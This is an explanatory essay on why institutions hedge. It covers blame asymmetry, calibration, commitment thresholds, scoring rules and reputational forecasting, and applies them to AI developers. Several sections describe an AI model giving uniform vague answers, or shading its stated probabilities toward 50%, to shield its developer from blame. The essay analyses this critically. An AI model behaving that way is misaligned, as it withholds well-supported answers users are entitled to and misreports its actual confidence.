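# Why institutions over-hedge, and how scoring rules could reward AI developers for calibrated answers

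## What hedging, calibration and asymmetric blame are

To hedge is to avoid committing oneself, as when someone who knows a good deal about a question replies that "it is complicated." A person or computer program that puts probabilities on claims is calibrated if about 80% of the claims it calls 80% likely turn out to be true, and likewise for other probabilities. Weather services and intelligence agencies have argued about hedging and calibration for decades. The argument now extends to the companies that build AI assistants, because people ask those assistants about disputed matters of fact and the companies' training choices shape the answers. Much of the worry concerns reward. Under asymmetric blame, a confident mistake brings a speaker heavy blame, a vague answer brings hardly any, and a confident answer that proves right earns little thanks, so the speaker does best by staying vague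 even where the evidence is clear.

### One question, three answers

Take the question whether the virus that causes COVID-19 came out of a laboratory or reached people from nature, and imagine three replies to it. "It came from a laboratory." "There is about a 60% chance that it came from a laboratory." "Experts disagree." (The 60% is an invention for the sake of the example.)

Now suppose somebody proves a natural origin. The first speaker was clearly wrong. The second speaker gave a natural origin a 40% chance, so this outcome alone can't refute her. But if she made fifty claims at 60% and only twenty proved true, she has been overstating her confidence. Neither origin could prove the third speaker wrong, because "experts disagree" is compatible with both. That claim would be false if the experts agreed, but we would learn that from a survey of experts, not from the origin of the virus.

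The American Central Intelligence Agency has given something like two of these replies. According to KSL's *CIA now says COVID-19 'more likely' to have come from lab*, the agency had said for years that it could not conclude either way, until its director, William Burns, asked his analysts for a clear determination. In January 2025, CBS News reported, the agency called a research-related origin "more likely", with "low confidence", and added that both origins remained plausible. It did not give a numerical probability. The judgment rested on fresh analysis of existing intelligence, not new evidence, according to Fortune (2025). That analysis may have changed the analysts' minds, or they may have leaned that way for some time and said less than they believed until someone asked. An outsider cannot tell which from the words "could not conclude", because a speaker who knows nothing and a speaker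 who is holding back can both use them.

The careful version did not reach every reader. Science Feedback, a fact-checking site, faulted a *Daily Mail* headline announcing that the CIA now said Covid "DID" come from a Chinese lab. Intelligence officials also told reporters that the question may never be resolved, because of a lack of cooperation from the Chinese authorities. In that case nobody could establish that the first of the three imaginary speakers was wrong, so he may be at less risk of blame than he appears.

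### Three meanings of hedging

Any account of hedging compares what a speaker reports with what the speaker believes. A credence is the probability that a speaker gives to a claim, between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Belief in this sense comes in degrees. Joyce (1998) writes of "graded or partial beliefs", and observes that most theorists of knowledge still treat full acceptance of a claim as the basic attitude.

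The oldest complaint is about vague wording. Kent, a historian who became one of the founders of American intelligence analysis, gives an example in *Words of Estimative Probability*. In March 1951 his office issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment of the US agencies, which called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the chairman and his colleagues had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the board members who had agreed on the wording what they had meant. One said about 20 to 80, another said 80 to 20, and the rest were in between. Because the phrase didn't commit them to any odds, they could all have claimed to have warned of an attack if one had come, and none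 of them was on record as having predicted one when it didn't.

Kent blamed this partly on carelessness, but he also thought that writers facing a difficult estimate look for a phrase that seems definite and yet "absolves us completely of the responsibility". He saw the same evasion in small words such as "appears". When a writer reports that something "appears" to be the case, readers can't tell to whom it appears, and the writer becomes "everybody or nobody at all".

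A speaker can also give a clear number that is closer to 50% than their actual belief, as when an analyst whose credence is 90% writes 65%. This is one form of shading (the other is moving an estimate toward the prevailing view). Readers can detect it only in a long record, where events given a 65% chance keep happening nine times in ten. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined more than 1,500 forecasts that one strategic assessment unit had produced over roughly six years. The forecasts were good. About 75% of the events given a 75% chance occurred, according to a plain-language account in the Canadian magazine Policy Options. The small misfit that remained was mostly underconfidence.

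The figures alone do not show whether those analysts honestly underrated what they knew or understated their confidence to be safe. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, suspect that the institutions push analysts toward underconfidence. They write that training in intelligence agencies draws attention to overconfidence and virtually ignores the opposite error. They also worry that analysts who must answer for their judgments will become less definite about everything, which would leave decision makers with "excessive uncertainty". They offer this as a hypothesis for testing.

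Weather forecasters use the word "hedging" in yet another way, and a reader who assumes the everyday meaning will take some of their papers to mean the opposite of what was intended. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, by Jolliffe and Stephenson, uses a definition from a 1967 paper by Murphy and Epstein, in which a forecaster hedges whenever she issues a probability higher or lower than the one she believes. Wilson and Ebert give the example of a forecaster who believes an event has a 50% chance but issues 20% in the hope of a better score. She has hedged by making her forecast more definite. A colleague who believes 70% and forecasts "70% chance of rain" instead of "rain" has hedged in the dictionary sense but not in the forecasters' sense. Wilson and Ebert add that a forecaster who must answer yes or no can hardly avoid hedging in their sense, since she is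 rarely certain of either.

Jolliffe (2008) notes in *The impenetrable hedge* that forecasters usually consider such hedging obviously undesirable. This is why they are interested in proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster cannot expect to improve her score by reporting anything other than her true credence.

Asymmetric blame produces a narrower fault than the one the forecasters define. A speaker who fears blame for a definite error says less than her credence supports, whether by using a vague phrase, shading a number toward 50%, or declining to answer. This is the kind of hedging that matters for judging an institution or an AI developer. Reporting 20% when she believes 50% is also a fault, but it is exaggeration and may need a different remedy.

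### How likely the claim is, and how good the evidence is

The CIA's "low confidence" describes the evidence for a judgment, which in this usage is deficient, inconclusive or contradictory. It does not give the odds that the judgment is true, so the phrase need not be a hedge, even though it looks like one. Friedman and Zeckhauser explain the distinction in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*. Probability is the chance that a statement is true, and confidence, as they use the word, is the degree to which an analyst thinks she has a sound basis for judging that chance.

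A probability and the soundness of its basis can vary independently. The chance of drawing a black card from a shuffled deck is one in two and the chance of drawing an ace is one in thirteen, but both numbers are equally well founded. In an election, two analysts might both give a candidate a 50% chance, one because a rigorous study shows a dead heat and the other because she has not looked into the race at all.

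Friedman and Zeckhauser's clearest example is al-Kibar, a building in Syria. In 2007 Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, told President Bush that the site was part of a Syrian weapons programme ("Of course it is"). In the same briefing he said he had only low confidence in this, because he could not find the programme's other parts, such as a reprocessing facility. By Hayden's account, Bush decided against a strike for that reason. Friedman and Zeckhauser give a second reason, which is that analysts thought the reactor was years away from producing weapons-grade material, so there was time to learn more.

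Friedman and Zeckhauser divide "confidence" into three parts: the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how far new information might shift the judgment. During the hunt for Osama bin Laden, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that he was living in a compound in Abbottabad at 95%, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. When President Obama asked why they differed, Morell said that his colleagues had had recent successes, whereas his own experience with the mistaken intelligence on Iraq's weapons had left him wary of circumstantial evidence. By the spring of 2011 officials still disagreed, but they had run out of feasible ways to learn more, so waiting would no longer have reduced the disagreement.

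Officials can apparently use all this information when they get it. Friedman and Zeckhauser gave short scenarios to 223 national security professionals at the US National War College. In one scenario, analysts put the chance that rebels were holding hostages in a certain compound at 60% or 75%, and the researchers varied the three kinds of confidence independently. Each kind separately influenced how respondents judged the decision. The researchers concede that a survey differs from a real crisis, but the results suggest that "about 60%, on thin evidence, and one good document could change it" is a better answer than "60%" alone. Saying only that "the evidence is limited" is a hedge if the speaker has a credence and leaves it out.

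### The 100-claim example

Suppose users put 100 disputed claims to an AI assistant, each phrased so that the evidence favours it. The evidence warrants a credence of 90% for 50 of them and 60% for the other 50. The assistant's credences match the evidence, and about 75 of the claims are true.

| Claims | Credence the evidence warrants | True, about | False, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with strong evidence | 90% | 45 | 5 |
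| 50 with weak evidence | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| All 100 | | 75 | 25 |

If the assistant reports 90% for the first group and 60% for the second, it is calibrated, because the stated probabilities match the frequencies. Its answers also have discrimination, meaning that true claims get higher probabilities on average than false ones. Weather forecasters distinguish discrimination from resolution, which CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, defines as how much the outcomes differ from one forecast to another. Discrimination is how much the forecasts differ from one outcome to another. The Developmental Testbed Center's *Attributes of Forecast Quality* describes it as roughly the inverse of resolution.

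Calibration alone is easy to achieve. An assistant that answered "75%" to every one of the 100 claims would also be calibrated, because 75 of them are true, but its answers would not discriminate between true and false claims. Similarly, a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every morning is calibrated but does not discriminate between wet and dry days. An assistant that answered "50%" every time would be neither calibrated nor discriminating.

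Uniform hedging means giving the same non-committal answer however strong the evidence is, as an assistant does when it replies "it is complicated" 100 times. Nobody can check that assistant's calibration without first deciding what probability the phrase stands for, and people tend to disagree about that, as Kent's board members did about "serious possibility".

An answer is hedged if it sounds more uncertain than the evidence warrants, so an honest "60%" is not a hedge, even if it is unsatisfying to read. For the weaker half of the claims, the evidence supports 60% and no more, and an assistant that called all 50 of them true would be wrong about 20 times. Kent gives the example of an officer describing reconnaissance photographs. The officer can simply state that the runway is 10,000 feet long, but says the airfield is "almost certainly" military because the evidence makes that about 90%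 likely. Dropping the qualifier would make the report less accurate. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) draws on nearly 400 declassified estimates to argue that analysts should assess uncertainty, and that current methods too often try to eliminate it.

"It is complicated" is a fair answer to some questions. Kent wanted to reserve the bare word "possible" for important matters on which nobody could set odds, and he warned that it would stop alerting readers if writers used it everywhere. Hedging every answer equally creates the same problem. A user who asks about one of the 50 strong claims doesn't get an answer that would be right nine times in ten, and she can't tell which half of the list her question came from.

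Asymmetric blame makes this useless assistant look like the safe one. An assistant that answers "true" to all 100 claims gives critics about 25 errors to point to. One that answers "true" only to the strong half and stays vague on the rest, which is sensible, still makes about 5. The uniform hedge produces no errors. If critics blame the developer heavily for each error and give it almost no credit for the 75 or 45 correct answers, the uniform hedge serves the developer best. Stated probabilities may not protect the developer either, because about 5 of the claims given 90% will prove false, and a critic can treat each as a confident mistake even though a 90% probability implies about that many errors.

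Whether real audiences assign blame this way is an empirical question, and Kent's experience is mixed evidence. His readers in government did not accept an open refusal. When the estimators tried to write that something was impossible to estimate, the readers often replied, "what are you paid for, anyway?" So the estimators wrote the estimate and filled it with ifs.

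## Finding the point at which a vague answer pays better than a definite one

Suppose that a developer earns credit C whenever its assistant gives a definite answer that proves right, suffers blame B whenever a definite answer proves wrong, and gets nothing either way for a vague answer. If the assistant's credence in a claim is p, a definite answer brings C with probability p and costs B with probability 1 − p. On average it is worth

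pC − (1 − p)B.

The vague answer is worth 0, so the definite answer pays better when pC is greater than (1 − p)B, which rearranges to

p > B / (B + C).

The fraction on the right is the commitment threshold, the credence above which a speaker gains by giving a definite answer. It depends only on the ratio of blame to credit. If the blame for an error is four times the credit for a correct answer, the threshold is 80%, whether the stakes are a few complaints or the survival of the company.

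Of the 100 disputed claims, 50 have a credence of 90% and 50 have a credence of 60%. With B = 4 and C = 1, the threshold is 80%, so the assistant should give definite answers on the 90% claims and stay vague on the rest. It will get about 45 right and 5 wrong, and score 45 − 20 = 25 points. If it gave definite answers on all 100, it would get about 75 right and 25 wrong, and score 75 − 100 = −25. If the blame rises to 19, the threshold becomes 95%, which is higher than the credence for any of the claims. Giving definite answers on just the 90% claims would then score 45 − 95 = −50, so the developer does best if the assistant hedges every answer, even though the evidence has not changed.

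Engineers who build classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, call this Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper. In the version in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), declining to answer carries a penalty c, and the program answers only if its probability of being right is above 1 − c. A penalty of 0.2 gives a threshold of 80%. This is the B = 4, C = 1 case in other units, because a vague answer scores one point less than a correct answer and an error scores five less. The program gives the same answer whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, so it doesn't need the exact figure, and someone who reads only "yes" can't tell which it was.

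Chow's rule takes the probabilities as given. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns that the rule is not appropriate when a program estimates its confidence from data and the estimates are inexact. At B = 4, an assistant that puts 90% on claims that are true only 70% of the time would answer those questions and lose an average of half a point on each. The survey also notes that the penalty for declining has to be smaller than the average penalty for a random guess, which is 0.5 on a yes-or-no question. This means that B, the blame, must exceed C, the credit. If they are equal, the threshold is 50%, and a speaker who always picks the more likely side never gains by being vague.

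The zero for vagueness is an assumption too. Kent's readers in government objected to open refusals, so a refusal cost his office something. If a vague answer costs d, the threshold falls to (B − d)/(B + C). With B = 19 and C = 1, any d above 1 brings the threshold under 90%, and the assistant answers the strong half of the list again. To get the same result by reducing blame alone, the developer's critics would have to cut B from 19 to below 9. A small charge for vagueness can therefore do the work of a large cut in blame, at least when the credit for a correct answer is small. (Some tests of AI models use the same arithmetic when they deduct marks for wrong answers.)

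### When the speaker can choose a number

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, compares betting on whether the ice on a lake will hold with going out on it. A bettor can propose odds that match her credence, but a skater "cannot arrange to fall in only part way". Suppose she thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad. Weighting each outcome by its odds gives 4 − 1 = 3, so she should skate. If the soaking were five times as bad, the result would be 4 − 5 = −1 and she should stay on the shore, because the commitment threshold would then be above her credence.

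Like the bettor, a speaker who can state a probability can conform partially by moving her number. How far she moves it under threat of blame depends on the details, but a simple model can illustrate the general pattern. The model is not a finding about real institutions.

Suppose that someone already scores the assistant with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and on this score alone the assistant does best by reporting its true credence p. Now add blame. When the claim that the assistant favoured proves false, critics impose an extra charge of λ(q − ½), where q is the probability it stated and λ (lambda) is the strength of the blame. A report of 50% or less incurs no charge. For reports from 50% upward, the expected loss is

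p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² + (1 − p)λ(q − ½).

The loss is smallest where its derivative, 2q − 2p + λ(1 − p), equals zero. That gives

q = p − λ(1 − p)/2,

with a floor at 50%. The floor exists because below 50% there is no more blame to escape, and a lower number would only worsen the Brier score.

| Strength of blame, λ | Best report at credence 60% | Best report at credence 80% | Best report at credence 90% |
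|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 1 | 50% | 70% | 85% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 8 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Reports on weak claims fall to the 50% floor first, because the speaker expects to be wrong about them more often. Moderate shading does limited damage if readers know about it. At λ = 1, a report of 70% can only come from a credence of 80%, so a reader who knows λ can recover the credence. This is no longer possible once reports reach the floor. At λ = 3, a report of 50% might come from any credence between 50% and 80%, and at λ = 8 the assistant hedges uniformly, reporting 50% for all 100 claims.

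The formula assumes that blame grows linearly with the stated probability. If critics instead ignored everything below 85% and attacked everything above it, reports would cluster just under 85%. The formula also assumes that the speaker knows how strong the blame will be and that somebody eventually establishes the truth. She gets no credit for boldness beyond what the Brier score already gives, and no benefit from looking well informed, which can move a forecast in other directions. Finally, the formula assumes that she cares about her average result. A developer that worries mainly about its worst result would hedge more than the table suggests.

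### What raises the blame or lowers the credit

Organisations can have a high threshold even if nobody in them is especially timid. If five reviewers must all approve a sentence, it has to satisfy the one with the highest threshold. But the five also share the blame for an error, so each may fear it less and set a lower threshold. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether superiors hold the whole chain responsible for an error or only the last person to sign.

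A large audience adds to the incentive to be vague. A definite answer on a disputed matter would infuriate some people if it were wrong, and they are more likely to write in than the people who would barely notice if it were right.

A wrong answer is easy to trace to the speaker, but the harm done by a vague one is not. If a user makes a poor decision because the answer she got was useless, she may never connect the two, and the speaker then takes no blame, however much she was harmed. Unequal attention can also create a high threshold even where blame and credit are equal in size. Suppose a noticed error brings as much blame as a noticed correct answer brings credit, but the audience notices 80% of errors and 20% of correct answers. The speaker then receives, on average, 0.8 units of blame per error and 0.2 units of credit per correct answer, so the threshold is 80%, and a definite answer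 benefits the speaker only if it is more likely than that to be right.

Mandel and Tetlock cite evidence that intelligence analysts are underconfident in their probability judgments in experiments, as well as in strategic forecasts. They object that intelligence agencies treat bias simply as something to reduce, when it can go in either direction and trainers need to know which way analysts lean, and how far, before correcting them. They suspect that the agencies' training causes general vagueness through "indiscriminate response-threshold shifts". In the terms used here, analysts would raise their commitment threshold on every question, even where it was already too high.

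The World Health Organization's handling of COVID-19 is a messier case. In Nature's *Why the WHO Took Two Years to Say COVID is Airborne* (2022), May Chu, a professor of epidemiology, explains that the organisation tends to be conservative in its recommendations to avoid putting out information that later proves incorrect. That caution may explain why it was slow to change its advice, but not why its first answer was so definite. According to the Colorado School of Public Health's page of the same title, the organisation stated early in the pandemic that the virus was not transmitted through the air, which was wrong. An institution can demand strong evidence for new claims while accepting weaker evidence for what it already believes.

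### When the user would want the same caution

A high threshold can still be right. If B and C are harms and benefits to the user instead of blame and credit to the speaker, the same algebra gives the right threshold.

Doctors have used this reasoning for decades. *The threshold model revisited* sets out Pauker and Kassirer's model for finding how probable a disease must be before treatment is better than no treatment. Let G be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H the harm of treating one who doesn't. The two options are equally good when the probability of disease is H/(H + G), which has the same form as B/(B + C). *How do physicians decide to treat* gives the example of a patient with a sore throat who may have a streptococcal infection. If an antibiotic would help an infected patient four times as much as it would harm an uninfected one, the doctor should prescribe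 it when the probability of infection is above 20%. If the harm were four times the benefit, she should prescribe it only above 80%.

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether a mushroom from her garden is safe to eat. A correct "yes" gets her a meal, but a wrong one could kill her. If she considers being poisoned 10,000 times as bad as going without the mushroom, her threshold for a "yes" is about 99.99%. An assistant that is only 99% sure is therefore doing what she would want when it won't say "yes", even if it may look evasive. The developer would also be in serious trouble if she died, so in this case it would want the same answer whether it was trying to avoid blame or protect her.

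Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid this sort of weighing because their work includes accepting or rejecting hypotheses. No hypothesis is ever completely verified, so a scientist must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. She should want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner sees the same decision in routine statistics, where a researcher who uses the 5% significance level accepts the risk of one mistake in twenty. According to a textbook he cites, the usual levels have no rigid theoretical justification.

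Rudner's argument gives limited support to an institution that hedges everything. It concerns moral consequences, such as deaths from a toxic drug, and not the embarrassment of the scientist who approved it. He also wanted scientists to be precise about their value judgments, and complained that they made them "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly". A developer that followed him would state which threshold it uses for each kind of question, and why.

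### Jeffrey's reply: report the probability

Jeffrey accepted most of Rudner's reasoning but drew the opposite conclusion. If accepting a hypothesis requires judging how serious an error would be, he argued, then scientists should not accept hypotheses at all, because they can't know what other people will use them for. In his example, a scientist has tested a batch of polio vaccine and found it free of active virus. A physician wants to give it to children, and a vet is deciding whether to give it to pet monkeys. The hypothesis that the vaccine is safe is the same for both uses, but the same probability might justify inoculating the monkeys and not the children.

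Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the evidence makes it 99% likely that the batch is safe, and that the physician's threshold is 99.9% and the vet's is 95%. If the scientist declares the batch safe, she misleads the physician, but if she declares it unsafe, the vet may reject a batch that meets the vet's own standard. Jeffrey notes that applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't solve the problem, because it gives the wrong answer to everyone with a lower one. If she reports "99%", both can decide for themselves. The one alternative Jeffrey allows is for her to make a separate decision about the hypothesis for each use.

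This matters for AI assistants because their developers can rarely know what a user will do with an answer. It also narrows the case for vagueness. The mushroom example justifies withholding a plain "yes", but not withholding the 99% estimate, which is enough for most people to decide not to eat the mushroom.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that to report that the probability is p is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is p, so the scientist must again decide whether she has enough evidence. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any other hypotheses. But he considered this objection one of the weightiest against his view, and thought the difficulties might be fatal to it. The view needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence confers probability, and would be hard to apply even with one. It also doesn't resemble ordinary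 science; books on electrodynamics, for example, list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them.

Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, extend Rudner's point. They write that an analyst wants to say true things, which leads her to say more and hedge less, but also wants to avoid error, which leads her to say less and hedge more. Stating a probability doesn't resolve this conflict, because she still has to choose how many possible sources of error to consider and how precise a figure to give. They add that people's degrees of belief are often indeterminate. So an analyst who has promised to report probabilities can still protect herself by reporting "somewhere between 30% and 95%".

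How much this matters depends on the user's threshold. Someone who will act on anything above 80% makes the same decision whether she hears 88% or 96%, so a rough probability is good enough for her. But a small error in the estimate could reverse the decision of a physician who needs 99.9%. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* argues that Jeffrey's ideal is achievable where the choice of method adds little further uncertainty and where others are unlikely to misunderstand or manipulate the reported probability. The second condition often fails when an assistant answers the public about politically disputed facts.

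Other critics doubt that advisers can confine themselves to probabilities. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments. She generalises his assumption about the form in which they must report and appeals to the difference between private and public decisions. An abstract for a talk at the AAP 2026 Conference, a philosophy meeting in Australia, points out that such advisers also help choose which actions and outcomes to consider. But in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) argue that Rudner's argument adds nothing to the familiar fact that science is fallible, and that setting standards of evidence by social values would weaken scientific conclusions. This dispute is about what scientists should accept, so even if Uygun Tunç and Tunç are right, the consequences of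 a mistake still matter to a user deciding whether to eat the mushroom.

### Betz's defence of hedged claims

Betz (2013, *In defence of the value free ideal*) agrees with Jeffrey that scientists can avoid choosing how much error to risk on other people's behalf, but he doesn't think they need probabilities to do it. When the evidence is too poor for a plain claim, they can make a weaker one by reporting a range, saying that an outcome is consistent with what they know, or stating what follows if one accepts a certain rate of error. His imaginary "frank scientist" tells a government that certain consequences of policy A are possible, that she can exclude certain consequences of policy B, and that elected politicians must decide how much risk to accept.

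Heather Douglas, a philosopher who revived Rudner's argument, objects that a statement of uncertainty may itself be mistaken, and that deciding whether it is accurate enough requires a moral judgment. Betz agrees that some such statements carry a real risk of error, but he argues that Douglas's objection fails because it requires all of them to. A scientist can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as the claim that plutonium is toxic. Such a claim could still be wrong, but nobody making a decision worries about that possibility.

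Applied carelessly, Betz's proposal would lead to the uniform hedge, because any answer becomes safe if the speaker weakens it enough. Betz accepts that in the extreme a scientist might simply admit complete ignorance. But he requires a hedge to make the uncertainty fully explicit, so it has to change with the evidence, and a scientist could not just answer "it is complicated" 100 times. His model is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, gave its authors. It distinguishes six states of knowledge. In the poorest, scientists hardly understand the process and may say so. In the next four, they can give, respectively, the direction of an effect, its order of magnitude, a range and the probability of an event. In the best, they can give a full probability distribution. An author who wrote "poorly understood" when she could have given a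 probability would not be following the guidance.

Betz also mentions a practical worry that politicians may ignore such careful advice, or make worse decisions because of it. He found no detailed evidence for this in the work of those who raised it, but thought it deserved investigation.

### Whose threshold is it?

Rudner, Jeffrey and Betz disagree about who should weigh the harm an error could do, but all three mean harm to the people who rely on the answer. The blame a speaker faces is separate from that harm, so we can test for over-hedging by comparing two thresholds for giving a definite answer. The user's threshold depends on the harm a wrong answer would do her and the good a right one would do. The speaker's threshold depends on the blame and credit the speaker can expect. Over-hedging is the amount by which the speaker's threshold exceeds the user's.

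Suppose that users of the 100-claim assistant have a threshold of 80%, because an error hurts them four times as much as a correct answer helps, while blame has pushed the developer's threshold to 95%. The 50 claims at 90% fall between the two thresholds. Vague answers on these claims spare users about 5 errors but deny them about 45 correct answers, a net loss of 25 points. If the users' own threshold were 95%, they would lose nothing from the vagueness. The developer's threshold can also be lower than the users'. A developer that profits when its assistant sounds sure may have a threshold of 60%, and users will then get definite answers that they would have been better off without.

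Outsiders can seldom observe a speaker's threshold directly, but they can compare how the speaker answers matched questions. Take two questions with equally strong evidence, one about whether a mushroom is safe to eat and one for a pub quiz. A speaker whose caution serves the user will answer the quiz question plainly and take more care over the mushroom. If it hedges both equally, the user's stakes don't explain its behaviour. Then take two questions with the same evidence and the same stakes for the user, where a wrong answer to only one would make a newspaper story. Extra vagueness on that question suggests self-protection. The evidence must match because newsworthy questions are often harder. The examiner should also count harm to third parties, such as someone a false answer would defame, since a speaker may be cautious for their sake.

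Users of the same assistant will have different thresholds. In a similar debate about scientific assessments for policy, Elabbar describes philosophers as divided over whether assessors should vary their standards of evidence or keep to one high standard, since each serves a different political virtue. An assistant that can state a probability has less need to choose between these, so the test is stricter for it. A user's high threshold may justify withholding a plain "yes", but it doesn't justify moving a probability toward 50%. In the shading model at λ = 3, an assistant with a credence of 90% reports 75%. A user with a threshold of 80% would act on the first figure but not on the second.

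## How the wish to look well informed distorts a forecast

Blame for errors can push a forecaster's estimate toward 50%, but removing the blame would not be enough to make her honest. If she wants to be thought well informed, she will still misreport, even when nobody minds a bold forecast and people judge overestimates and underestimates alike. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) explain why in *The strategy of professional forecasting*. She shades her forecast toward what the public already believes, which for a yes-or-no question might be 95% as easily as 50%, so a shaded forecast can still sound definite.

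### Looking better by forecasting worse

Take an economist who must forecast next year's growth. Measure growth as a distance from the rate the public expects, so that the public expectation (the prior mean, μ) is 0. The economist also has private evidence, called a signal, which equals the true figure plus a random error. Both the public's uncertainty and her error follow bell curves. The precision of each is one divided by its variance: ν for the public information and τ for her signal. Her honest forecast is the average of the two, weighted by precision:

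h = (τs + νμ)/(τ + ν).

If both precisions are 1 and her signal s is 2, the honest forecast is 1.

A year later, everybody sees the true figure and judges her talent. Potential employers already have the public information, so they want to know how good her private signal was. They infer the signal from her forecast and compare it with the outcome. If they assume she was honest, they double her forecast of 1 and conclude that her signal was 2.

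This makes her look worse than she needs to. She expects growth of 1, so she expects her signal to turn out one unit too high. She would rather they thought her signal had been 1, and she can give that impression by forecasting 0.5. This improves her reputation, because the expected squared gap between the signal they infer and the outcome falls from 1.5 to 0.5. But it also makes her forecast less accurate, raising its expected squared error from 0.5 to 0.75.

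In general, the honest forecast weights the signal by τ/(τ + ν), and the shaded forecast weights it by the square of that, which here is a quarter instead of a half. The incentive to shade disappears if the public knows nothing beforehand, because there is no public information to mix in, or if her signal is perfect.

A forecaster's caution also depends on her not knowing how talented she is. Better forecasters tend to depart further from the public expectation, so one who knows she is good may exaggerate to show it. In their handbook chapter *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013) explain that forecasters are cautious when the public has little idea what will happen, because departing from its expectation then proves little, and exaggerate when the public is fairly sure.

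If readers promised beforehand to judge the forecaster only on the gap between her forecast and the outcome, her best choice would be the honest forecast of 1. A proper scoring rule is a promise of this kind. But anyone looking for talent has a reason to break the promise once the forecast is in, because they can learn more about her talent from the signal behind it.

### What survives once readers expect shading

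Suppose readers learn that she reports a quarter of her signal. They multiply her forecast by four, so a forecast of 0.5 again reveals a signal of 2. She still wants them to infer 1, so she now forecasts 0.25. Each time they adjust, she halves the number again. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that no rule that gives every signal its own forecast can last once readers understand it.

Cruder messages can be credible. In the simplest example, the forecaster says "high" if her signal is above the public expectation and "low" if it is below. With both precisions at 1, a reader should take "high" to mean +0.56 and "low" to mean −0.56. Signals of 2 and 0.1 both produce "high", although the honest forecasts would have been 1 and 0.05. She has no reason to lie about the direction, because a positive signal makes her think growth will probably be above 0, so "high" is more likely to look right afterwards.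 But she cannot credibly convey how strong her evidence is. There is also an equilibrium, meaning a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own behavior, where she sends the same message whatever her signal and readers ignore it. Uniform hedging can therefore arise even when forecasters are not blamed more for one kind of error than for another.

With public information alone, the expected squared error of readers' best estimate is 1. An honest forecast would cut it to 0.5, but the two-word version cuts it only to 0.68, so readers lose a little over a third of the benefit. A calibration check would not catch this, because when she says "high", growth averages +0.56, just as a careful reader would assume. The forecast loses discrimination, as readers can no longer tell whether her evidence is strong or weak.

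Ottaviani and Sørensen note the irony that, according to The Economist, a sample of London dustmen did surprisingly well at forecasting economic variables. Dustmen presumably have no reputation as forecasters to protect, but the anecdote is only weak evidence that concern for reputation distorts forecasts.

### When the most accurate forecaster takes the prize

Some forecasters compete for a prize instead. The Wall Street Journal, for instance, has run a forecasting survey twice a year and usually rewarded the most accurate forecaster with a write-up. In a contest like this, forecasters gain more from being right when few others made the same forecast.

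Ottaviani and Sørensen model a contest with a very large number of forecasters, in which those who forecast the outcome correctly share the prize. Everyone gives some weight to the public expectation of 0, so far more forecasters are right when the outcome is near 0 than when it is far away. Our economist with a signal of 2 has the best chance of being right if she forecasts 1. But a bell curve is nearly flat at its top, so moving her forecast slightly further from 0 barely reduces that chance, while the number of people she would have to share with drops steadily.

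If all her rivals were honest, her best forecast would be 2, which ignores the public information. But her rivals reason the same way, and as their forecasts spread out, she gains less from an extreme one. In equilibrium, everyone gives their own signal a weight of 0.62, so she forecasts 1.24. Compared with forecasting 1, this lowers her chance of hitting the outcome by about 5%, but she would share the prize with about 10% fewer people. Ranking forecasters by a proper score can similarly tempt them to exaggerate, even though the score alone rewards honesty.

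Most forecasters probably care about both their reputation and their rank. Marinovic and colleagues combine the two motives, using θ (theta) for the weight on reputation divided by the weight on the contest. If θ is not too large, the forecast is (1 − α)μ + αs, and the weight on the private signal is

α = [√(τ(4ν + τ) − 8θν²/(τ + ν)) − τ] / 2ν.

With both precisions at 1, this becomes (√(5 − 4θ) − 1)/2.

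| Reputation relative to contest, θ | Weight on the signal, α | Forecast when the signal is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (contest only) | 0.62 | 1.24 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 (honest) |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 1 (the limit) | 0 | 0 |

The forecast is honest only when θ equals τν/[2(τ + ν)], which is a quarter here. If the public information were twice as precise, it would be a third. So if an employer found a mixture of rewards that produced honest forecasts on one question, the same mixture might not work on the next. As θ approaches 1, the information in the forecast falls to zero, and above 1 the forecaster goes back to sending coarse messages.

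Below the limit, a reader who knows θ can undo the distortion, since dividing 1.24 by 0.62 gives back the signal of 2. For this reason, Marinovic and colleagues suggest that judging forecasters only against one another might produce more informative, though exaggerated, forecasts. That could work for a bank with a research department, but it would be a poor way to reward an AI assistant, because most of the public will take its numbers at face value.

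### Copying whoever spoke first

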